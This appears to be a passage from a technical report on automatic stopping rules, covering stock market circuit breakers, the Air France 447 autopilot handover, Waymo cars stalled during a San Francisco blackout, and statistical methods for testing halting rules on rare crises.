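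Studies of other markets disagree as well. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), David Cho and colleagues examined the Taiwan stock exchange, where a share's price could move by at most 7 per cent a day. They found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but had only weak evidence that the same happened near the lower one. In a 1997 study of US Treasury bond futures, Marcelle Arak and Richard Cook found, if anything, a slight tendency for prices to move away from the limit. A magnet effect therefore seems plausible in China, where the levels were close together and traders had no experience of the rule, but its size is unknown.

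Low thresholds were a separate problem. An Associated Press article in the Jamaica Gleaner, *World could face months of Chinese market aftershocks* (2016), cites an estimate by the consultancy IHS Global Insight that the halts would have occurred 20 times in the last quarter of 2015. That is about one trading day in three, which seems too high for a quarter calmer than the preceding summer. But even a fraction of that rate would mean the thresholds were too low for a rule meant for emergencies.

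### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the flight control system responded as its designers had intended. It rejected the unreliable readings, disconnected the autopilot and the automatic engine control, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigators' findings.

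The crew lost several aids at once because all of them depended on airspeed. They had to fly by hand at night, with conflicting speed displays, and at high altitude, where small control movements have large effects. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and *stalled*, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* states that the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

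Neither pilot called for the standard drill for unreliable airspeed, and neither had training in flying the aircraft by hand at that altitude. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators attributed the pilots' excessive control movements partly to surprise and shock at the disconnection. The speed readings became valid again after about a minute, but the aircraft stayed in its reduced mode and no automated system took control back from the pilots.

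The stall warning also failed, in a way that resembles the rejection of oil prices in 2020. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the software treated the readings behind the warning as invalid, so the warning stopped when the stall was deepest. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

The disconnection is hard to criticize, since an autopilot that relies on a false airspeed can also crash an aircraft. The investigators reviewed 13 earlier losses of speed readings on similar Airbus aircraft, none of which ended in an accident. Crews could therefore usually survive the handover, but some were likely to manage it worse than others, and the airline hadn't prepared its crews for it.

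European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of speed probe involved. The investigators recommended practice in manual flying at high altitude and more realistic training for surprises. The handover could also be less abrupt. The aircraft was in steady level flight when the readings failed, so an automatic mode that held its pitch and engine power would have roughly followed the drill for pilots and given them time to work out what had happened.

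### Driverless cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the reply.

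Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days later, says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities commission gives a timeline. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood still at intersections while they waited for a response. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55.

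According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, so the number caused by unanswered requests is unknown.

City agencies identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car before other units could get through. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of their call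 time on hold, including 53 minutes on a single call. The agencies acknowledge that their records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Reporting delays may explain this, but the suspension also left the cars on the streets, where they still had to park or drive back through the same dark intersections and traffic. A fleet-wide halt at 3 p.m., when requests were still normal, would probably have gone much more smoothly.

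Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while Waymo attributes the delays in its filing to the number of requests. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In all these accounts, cars stood still because they were waiting for people who couldn't answer in time.

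Waymo had already seen the same hotline fail six months before the blackout, under a much smaller load. The SFMTA notes that on 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In April, the California DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules require companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds. They also let local officials close an area to driverless cars, and companies must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV was already drafting rules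 before the blackout, so they aren't purely a response to it.

The city also asked the utilities commission to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size. In September, Baker (2026) proposed the commission's next set of rules in *Track 1A Decision*. They cover permits, airports and vehicle design but not emergency planning. The proceeding remains open.

Long stops happened again on 4 July 2026, when heavy traffic held some Waymo cars until their batteries ran out (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). A car can wait safely only as long as its battery lasts.

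### When everyone asks for help at once

A shock tends to trigger many stops at once, because the systems monitor the same prices, traffic lights or speed readings. It also adds work for the people who are supposed to take over. San Francisco's emergency line received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and its dispatchers also spent time on hold with Waymo.

Suppose a company runs 800 driverless cars and has 20 remote workers, each of whom needs one minute to answer a request. On an ordinary day, each car has a 1 per cent chance of sending a request in any minute. If the requests are independent, the company gets eight a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. More than 20 arrive in only about one minute out of 12,000, so the workers seem to have ample spare capacity.

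Now suppose that all 800 cars send requests in the same minute, once every 100 minutes. The workers then need 40 minutes to answer them all, but their average workload hasn't changed, so a manager who looked only at that average would see no difference.

Most real cases lie in between, but a little correlation has a large effect, as it did on LTCM's bets. A correlation of just 0.02 between any two cars' requests raises the standard deviation of requests per minute from 2.8 to 11.6. A company could easily overlook a correlation that small in its records from ordinary days.

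Requests also keep arriving for as long as the blackout lasts. Suppose each moving car reaches a dark light every five minutes and asks for help at one in four lights, or once every 20 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, 40 requests would arrive each minute, twice what the workers can answer. The queue stops growing when 400 cars are stopped in the street waiting for help, because waiting cars can't ask again and the 400 still moving make only 20 requests a minute.

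| Situation | Requests per minute if no car had to queue | Cars standing still | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 20 workers | 8 | 8 | 1 minute |
| Blackout, 20 workers | 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Blackout, 30 workers | 40 | 200 | 7 minutes |
| Blackout, 20 workers, cars ask at one light in ten | 16 | 16 | About 1 minute |
| Blackout, 20 workers, 500 cars already parked | 15 | 14 | About 1 minute |

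In this example, hiring 50% more workers still leaves a quarter of the fleet stuck. The problem nearly disappears if the cars ask for help less often, or if most of them park before the queue forms. But asking less often is safe only if the cars can handle dark traffic lights without help, and they have to park while they can still reach a suitable space. The example also leaves out a feedback that would make the blackout's effects worse, since cars stopped at an intersection block the ones behind them.

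### Which remedies have evidence

The best evidence is for stops that a venue or authority coordinates, but how well they work depends heavily on their design. The futures recovered just after the five-second pause in 2010, though a single event can't show that the pause caused the recovery. In March 2020, falls of 7 per cent halted US share trading on four days, but none reached the 13 per cent threshold. An industry working group later concluded that those halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members included the exchanges that run the mechanism. China's experience shows that a coordinated stop can also go badly.

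Halts also need to be coordinated across related products. On 24 August 2015, the price bands introduced after the flash crash triggered nearly 1,300 separate halts in US shares and funds. Traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading, so rules that protected each security made it harder to trade the rest.

Staggered thresholds would prevent firms from all withdrawing at the same price. If 20 firms spread their limits evenly between falls of 3 and 7 per cent, about half would still be buying after a fall of 5 per cent, whereas none would be if they had all set their limits at 5 per cent. There is little direct evidence that staggering works, and a sudden fall of 8 per cent would still stop all 20. Firms also have little reason to choose the highest limit, since the last to stop takes the largest losses. A regulator or exchange would probably have to assign the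 limits or pay firms to keep quoting.

If a system reduces its service instead of stopping, others don't have to take over the whole task. A trading firm can quote smaller amounts with a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, as some did in 2010, and a car can slowly cross an intersection whose signals are out without asking a remote worker for help. The 7,000 crossings in San Francisco suggest that Waymo's cars could usually do this, but the company hasn't published how many of them involved a remote worker. There are also no public results from a comparable blackout since Waymo changed its software. Regulators can also reduce a service. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that by October 2026 the DMV had barred the cars from the state's freeways instead of stopping them altogether.

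Reserve staffing has the least public evidence. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for its entire fleet. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the company couldn't say how many more it had hired to handle surges. Reserve workers are also expensive because most sit idle on ordinary days, so companies may be tempted to rely on emergency workers instead. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, notes that city officials and Waymo agree that firefighters and police already move too many disabled cars.

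California's new power to close an area combines a coordinated stop with reduced service, since the rest of the fleet can keep running. It works only if the cars inside can still move. A car waiting for a remote worker's permission to cross an intersection can't leave within two minutes if the queue for an answer is 20 minutes long. The company would need to give such cars a way out that doesn't depend on that queue.

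## Testing a stopping rule on shocks it has not seen

China's circuit breaker ran for four trading days before the regulator suspended it, and Waymo learned how its queue of requests would behave only when the traffic lights went out. Such faults are hard to find in a test because the events that matter most are missing from the data. Past crises are an imperfect substitute, because the designer has usually already used them to choose the features and set the thresholds. A rule that halts in 2008 and 2020 may do so only because the designer tuned it to halt in those years.

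### What to measure

Before counting false and missed halts, the designer has to decide which past days called for a halt. *Are Crises Predictable?* (2020), a review of early-warning systems for currency and stock markets, criticises most studies for defining a crisis by an arbitrary cut-off on a single index. Moving the cut-off after seeing the results can turn a false halt into a correct one.

The count also depends on how the system would have done without the halt, which shadow running can show. Similarly, when a language model declines a question, *I-CALM* (2026) makes it give its best guess anyway, which shows whether the refusal prevented an error.

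A correct alarm can still lead to a false halt. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) points out that an alarm on fault-free data isn't necessarily false, since conditions may have changed. If trading volume doubles because an exchange has cut its fees, the novelty score should rise, but halting would be a mistake if the forecasts were as good as before.

The costs of halting matter as well as the counts. Suppose the index falls by 2 per cent of its starting price each day for ten days. The trading system holds 80 units and would lose 16 without a halt. Under its rule, it halts after three days, sells 44 units and keeps 36.

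| Measure | Calculation | Units of value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss during the delay of three days | 80 × 6% | 4.8 |
| Exit cost | 44 × 2% | 0.9 |
| Loss on the units kept | 36 × 14% | 5.0 |
| Loss avoided | 16 − 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Gain forgone if the index regains 10% before the restart | 44 × 10% | 4.4 |

The halt leaves the owner only 0.9 better off, before the cost of buying back the 44 units. One more day of delay would have eliminated the benefit. A designer who reported only the loss avoided would make the rule look much better than it was.

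The main measure for abstention on single cases is selective risk (the error rate among answered cases) at a fixed answer rate. A lending rule that accepts 40 per cent of applicants with a 2 per cent default rate isn't necessarily better than one that accepts 80 per cent with a 3 per cent default rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at matched answer rates. The designer should also report results over all cases. If a system answers 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 665 right, 95 per cent of its answers are correct, but only 66.5 per cent of all cases get a correct answer.

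### How an average can hide failures in a crisis

Crisis days are too rare in most records to affect an average much. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, studied forecasts of the next day's price range for 11 US exchange-traded funds. Their system built 90 per cent conformal intervals from its 250 most recent errors and adjusted the intervals after each hit or miss.

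Over 3,520 trading days from 2012 to 2025, the intervals contained the outcome 90.0 per cent of the time. On the 156 days (4.4 per cent of the total) that followed a VIX reading of 30 or more, coverage fell to 75.8 per cent. The figure for 50 large US shares was 77.6 per cent.

After a long calm, the 250 most recent errors include none from the last crisis. To test whether any old errors would help, Han and Lin ran a control on the funds in which the system combined recent errors with the same number of old ones, chosen in different ways. They kept the permitted error rate fixed. With recent errors alone, interval coverage was 69.9 per cent on high-VIX days.

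| Old errors that the system used | Interval coverage on high-VIX days |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 74.2% |
| The oldest available | 76.1% |
| Errors from days with a similar VIX level | 83.0% |

Using errors from similar days helped most, but coverage was still below 90 per cent. In the main experiment, a version that kept every older error from similar days reached 90.1 per cent, but its intervals were about 60 per cent wider than those based on recent errors alone.

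The 156 days come from only 13 episodes, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. On a score that penalises both width and misses, using errors from similar days did better than using recent errors in ten of the 13 episodes for the funds and nine for the shares. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least nine of 13 about 27 per cent of the time. The overall advantage remained when any single episode was removed, but Han and Lin consider 13 episodes too few to draw conclusions at the episode level. The study also provides little evidence about day C of the running example, because most of these episodes had precedents.

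### How few crises a 30-year record holds

Only three of the 13 episodes began after the VIX had stayed below 30 for at least 250 trading days. At the same rates, a 30-year record would contain about 28 episodes, six of them after a long calm. That record would have about 7,560 trading days, but only the days when a halt is needed can test whether a rule misses one.

Suppose a rule halted in all six of those crises. If its true missed-halt rate is $p$ and the crises are independent, the chance of six successes is $(1-p)^6$. The upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

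$$p=1-0.05^{1/6}\approx0.39$$

A rule that misses more than one crisis in three on average could therefore still have a perfect record over 30 years. The table gives the upper limit for other numbers of crises.

| Crises in the record | Upper limit if the rule missed none | Upper limit if it missed one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 6 | 39% | 58% |
| 13 | 21% | 32% |
| 28 | 10% | 16% |

The rule would have to halt correctly in 59 crises in a row to bring the limit below 5 per cent. At six crises every 30 years, that would take almost 300 years. Counting all 28 episodes gives a lower limit, but several may belong to the same wider crisis, and a rule that handles one may handle the others for the same reason.

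False halts are much easier to measure than missed halts. If a rule halts needlessly twice a year, a 30-year record contains 60 examples, and the true rate is probably between 1.5 and 2.6 a year. A designer may therefore reduce false halts without noticing that missed halts have become more likely.

Comparing two rules on so few crises is just as difficult. Sanderink used eight periods, five of them labelled as crises, to test the rule that closes a share-trading strategy after poor realised results. That rule gave the right verdict in seven periods, and a rule based on the VIX did in five. Both were right in four of the five crises. If two rules each had a three-quarters chance of being right in any period, independently of each other, their scores would still differ by two or more about 38 per cent of the time. The verdicts are also based on averages over each period, so a period can count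 as "correctly active" even if the rule kept the strategy out of the market on most days.

### Leaving out a crisis, or everything after a date

A designer can test whether a rule works without having seen a particular crisis by deleting that crisis from the data:

1. Fix the definition of a crisis, and mark where each one starts and ends.
2. Remove one whole crisis, along with nearby days whose outcomes overlap with it.
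3. Refit the model, the scaling of the features and every threshold on the remaining data.
4. Run the rule through the removed crisis and record the halts, delays and losses.
5. Put the crisis back and repeat with the next one.

Removing random days instead would leave neighbouring days in the data and make the test too easy. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured a similar error with records of aircraft engines. When 95 per cent intervals were calibrated on engines already used in training, they were 10 to 30 per cent narrower than when calibrated on separate engines. Coverage on new engines fell by two to six percentage points, and by up to 12 points in the worst group.

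When a rule is tested on one crisis and trained on the others, it can learn from later events, so the 2020 crash may help it handle 2008. *The Cost of a Free Lunch* (2026), a study of US derivatives markets, leaves out one calendar year at a time despite this drawback. Training only on earlier years would be more realistic but would leave too few years for testing. Like the experiment that removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data, this test shows whether the remaining cases are an adequate substitute for those left out, but not how the rule would perform in a crisis unlike any of them.

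A date cut-off is closer to real use. The designer fixes the whole system using data up to a certain date, then runs it forward unchanged. Lawal and colleagues did this with an air-quality sensor in an Italian city, training on data from before December 2004. On hours held out from the same months, the intervals of all four methods they followed contained the true value 93 to 97 per cent of the time. From December to March, one method's monthly coverage was only 69 to 74 per cent, a drop that an operator could not have foreseen from the earlier results.

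The cut-off doesn't remove the designer's hindsight. Somebody who builds a "2019" system in 2026 knows about the pandemic and may choose features that would have detected it. A language model can cause the same problem if it was trained on news articles written after the cut-off. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording every model version and the date its training data end.

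### Shifting the data by degrees

A designer can use artificial shifts to test a rule many times at several levels of severity. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 ways of producing 95 per cent intervals on seven engineering datasets. In the mildest test, they split the data at random. A *soft shift* made some conditions more common without introducing new ones. In a *hard shift*, the test cases came from conditions that were rare or absent in training. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete.

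Eleven of the methods always gave a finite interval. The other was weighted conformal prediction, which abstains by returning an infinite one.

| Test | Average coverage of the 11 methods | Weighted method: cases declined | Weighted method: coverage when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 81–96% | 5% | 96% |
| Soft shift | 81–94% | 22% | 95% |
| Hard shift | 40–75% | 85% | 88% |

The weighted method declined more cases as the shift became more severe, as a stopping rule should. But it can still be wrong on the few cases it answers. On the concrete data under the hard shift, it answered only about eight cases per run, and its intervals contained the true value for 67 per cent of them.

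"Hard shift" also covers two different problems. On the five datasets where the test inputs lay outside the training range, the 11 methods averaged 46 per cent coverage. On the other two, the test inputs overlapped with the training inputs but their relationship to the outcome had changed, and coverage averaged 81 per cent. The weighted method answered 63 per cent of cases on one of these two datasets and 32 per cent on the other. Its coverage was good on both, but no guarantee applied, and a different change in the relationship could have made it much worse.

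The designer also chooses the direction of an artificial shift, so a rule that works on older and older concrete might still fail if the supplier changed the cement.

Another approach is to look for unusual cases within ordinary data. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, trained neural networks to predict a value, put an interval around it and decide whether to abstain, all together. They compared this learned rule for abstaining with a simpler one that abstains when the same network's interval is wide. Under both rules, the network answered about 70 per cent of cases.

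The test covered 18 datasets. In each, the shifted tail was the highest fifth of values of the input most closely related to the size of the errors. The learned gate's abstention rate rose by a median of 0.19 in the tail, compared with 0.05 for the width rule, and the gate's rate rose more on 15 datasets. On some datasets, the width rule abstained less often in the tail than elsewhere, and on two, both the gate and the width rule did.

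The width rule did badly because it rejected wide intervals, which were less likely to miss the outcome than narrow ones. It therefore often discarded cases that the network had handled correctly. At an answer rate near 70 per cent, the accepted intervals missed the outcome 11.3 per cent of the time under the width rule and 5.4 per cent under the learned gate.

Rubi and Katz's results are better evidence about difficult cases than about unprecedented ones. They used the errors to choose the tail, and in most of the datasets they split the data at random, so the networks had already trained on similar cases. A learned gate might react much less to conditions absent from its training data.

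### Invented shocks and silent running

A simulator can produce as many crises as its designer wants. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator based on 66 real events. In 500 runs it produced 88 crashes, defined as a price fall of at least 1.93 per cent within one second. If a rule halted in all 88, the upper limit on its missed-halt rate would be 3.3 per cent, but that limit would apply only to crashes in the simulator. The 1.93 per cent threshold comes from the real events, so the simulated crashes resemble past ones by design.

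Invented scenarios are more useful for testing whether the controls respond properly. A broker can feed its software a price of −$37.63 without knowing how likely a negative price is. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews 15 published designs for trading agents built on language models and finds none that can halt trading without consulting the model. It then describes a simulated market in which agents react to a fake headline, with and without outside controls and trading pauses. Such a test can reveal a missing control or several agents selling at once, but only in scenarios that someone has thought of.

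In silent running, the stopping rule runs on new data and records when it would have halted the live system, without halting it. Because the system keeps acting, the operator can see whether each halt would have been false, which is often impossible after a real halt.

Hospitals already test models this way, in silent trials that hide the software's results from clinicians. A British evaluation began with such a phase, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using one to count how often patients fall outside what a model's data support. From that count, a hospital could estimate how many cases its doctors would have to take over. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, reports that silent trials have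 no formal guidance and that hospitals run and describe them in different ways.

The main limitation of a silent trial is that it may be too short to include a crisis. If a crisis comes once every five years on average, a one-year trial has only an 18 per cent chance of including one. The trial also can't show the exit cost of a real halt, or whether the people who should take over would respond in time.

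### Thresholds fitted to past crises

A designer who tries enough rules will find one that fits every past crisis by chance. Suppose a designer tests 200 useless rules on six past crises, and each rule has an even chance of halting in any given crisis. Each rule then has a one in 64 chance of halting in all six. If the rules are independent, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them does. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes an investor who tests ten thousand settings of a trading rule and keeps the best, which would look good even if the data were pure noise.

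The *probability of backtest overfitting* measures this problem. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) calculates it by dividing the history into 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. For each choice, it takes the rule that did best on those eight blocks and ranks it against the other rules on the remaining eight. The probability is the share of choices in which that rule ranks in the bottom half. The shortage of crises still limits this method for stopping rules. If six crises fall in six different blocks, the half used to pick the best rule contains two or fewer of them in 30 per cent of the choices.

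Ordinary validation doesn't solve the problem either. Lawal and colleagues tuned their methods on training data and checked whether the improvements carried over. Improvements in validation correlated at 0.33 with improvements on a random split and 0.40 under a soft shift, but only 0.04 under a hard one. In one method, changing the formula for how similarity fades with distance cut hard-shift coverage from 100 to 54 per cent on one dataset and raised it from 25 to 72 per cent on another. The designer could not have told from the training data which to expect.

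*When Alpha Breaks* (2026), an earlier study of the rule Sanderink tested, acknowledges that the rule could be overfitted to the 2024 failure, the only one in the data reserved for the final test. It therefore adds other periods, including one called "COVID recovery". That period starts in June 2020, after the crash in February and March, so it doesn't show how the rule would have handled the crash.

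The safest thresholds don't depend on past crises. The designer can set a loss limit by what the owner can afford to lose, and a minimum effective sample size by the precision the decision requires. If the designer tunes a threshold on past crises, the report should list every version tried and give results for nearby values. A rule that catches all six crises at a threshold of 3.0 but only three at 3.2 has probably been fitted to those crises.

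### Reporting a rule that has never fired

Suppose a rule has run for five years without halting anything. If false halts occur independently, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that their true rate is below 0.6 a year. But if there was no crisis during those years, the rule couldn't have missed one, and its missed-halt rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The report should therefore state how many periods met the definition of a crisis.

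It should also show how close the signals came to their limits. If the novelty score never rose above half its limit, conditions may have been calm, or the limit may be too high for the rule ever to fire. The operator can check this by running the rule on data for an extreme day and confirming that it cancels the right orders and alerts the right person. Oil prices had never been negative before April 2020, so a report from Interactive Brokers that its automatic safeguard had never failed at a negative price would not have shown that the safeguard worked.

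Results from real, left-out and simulated crises belong in separate columns. Adding 88 simulated successes to six real ones would lower the upper limit on the missed-halt rate from 39 to 3 per cent without adding any evidence about real markets. Each change to the rule should also be dated. If the operator raises a threshold after four years, the new version starts with no live record, and the earlier years count only as a historical test of it.
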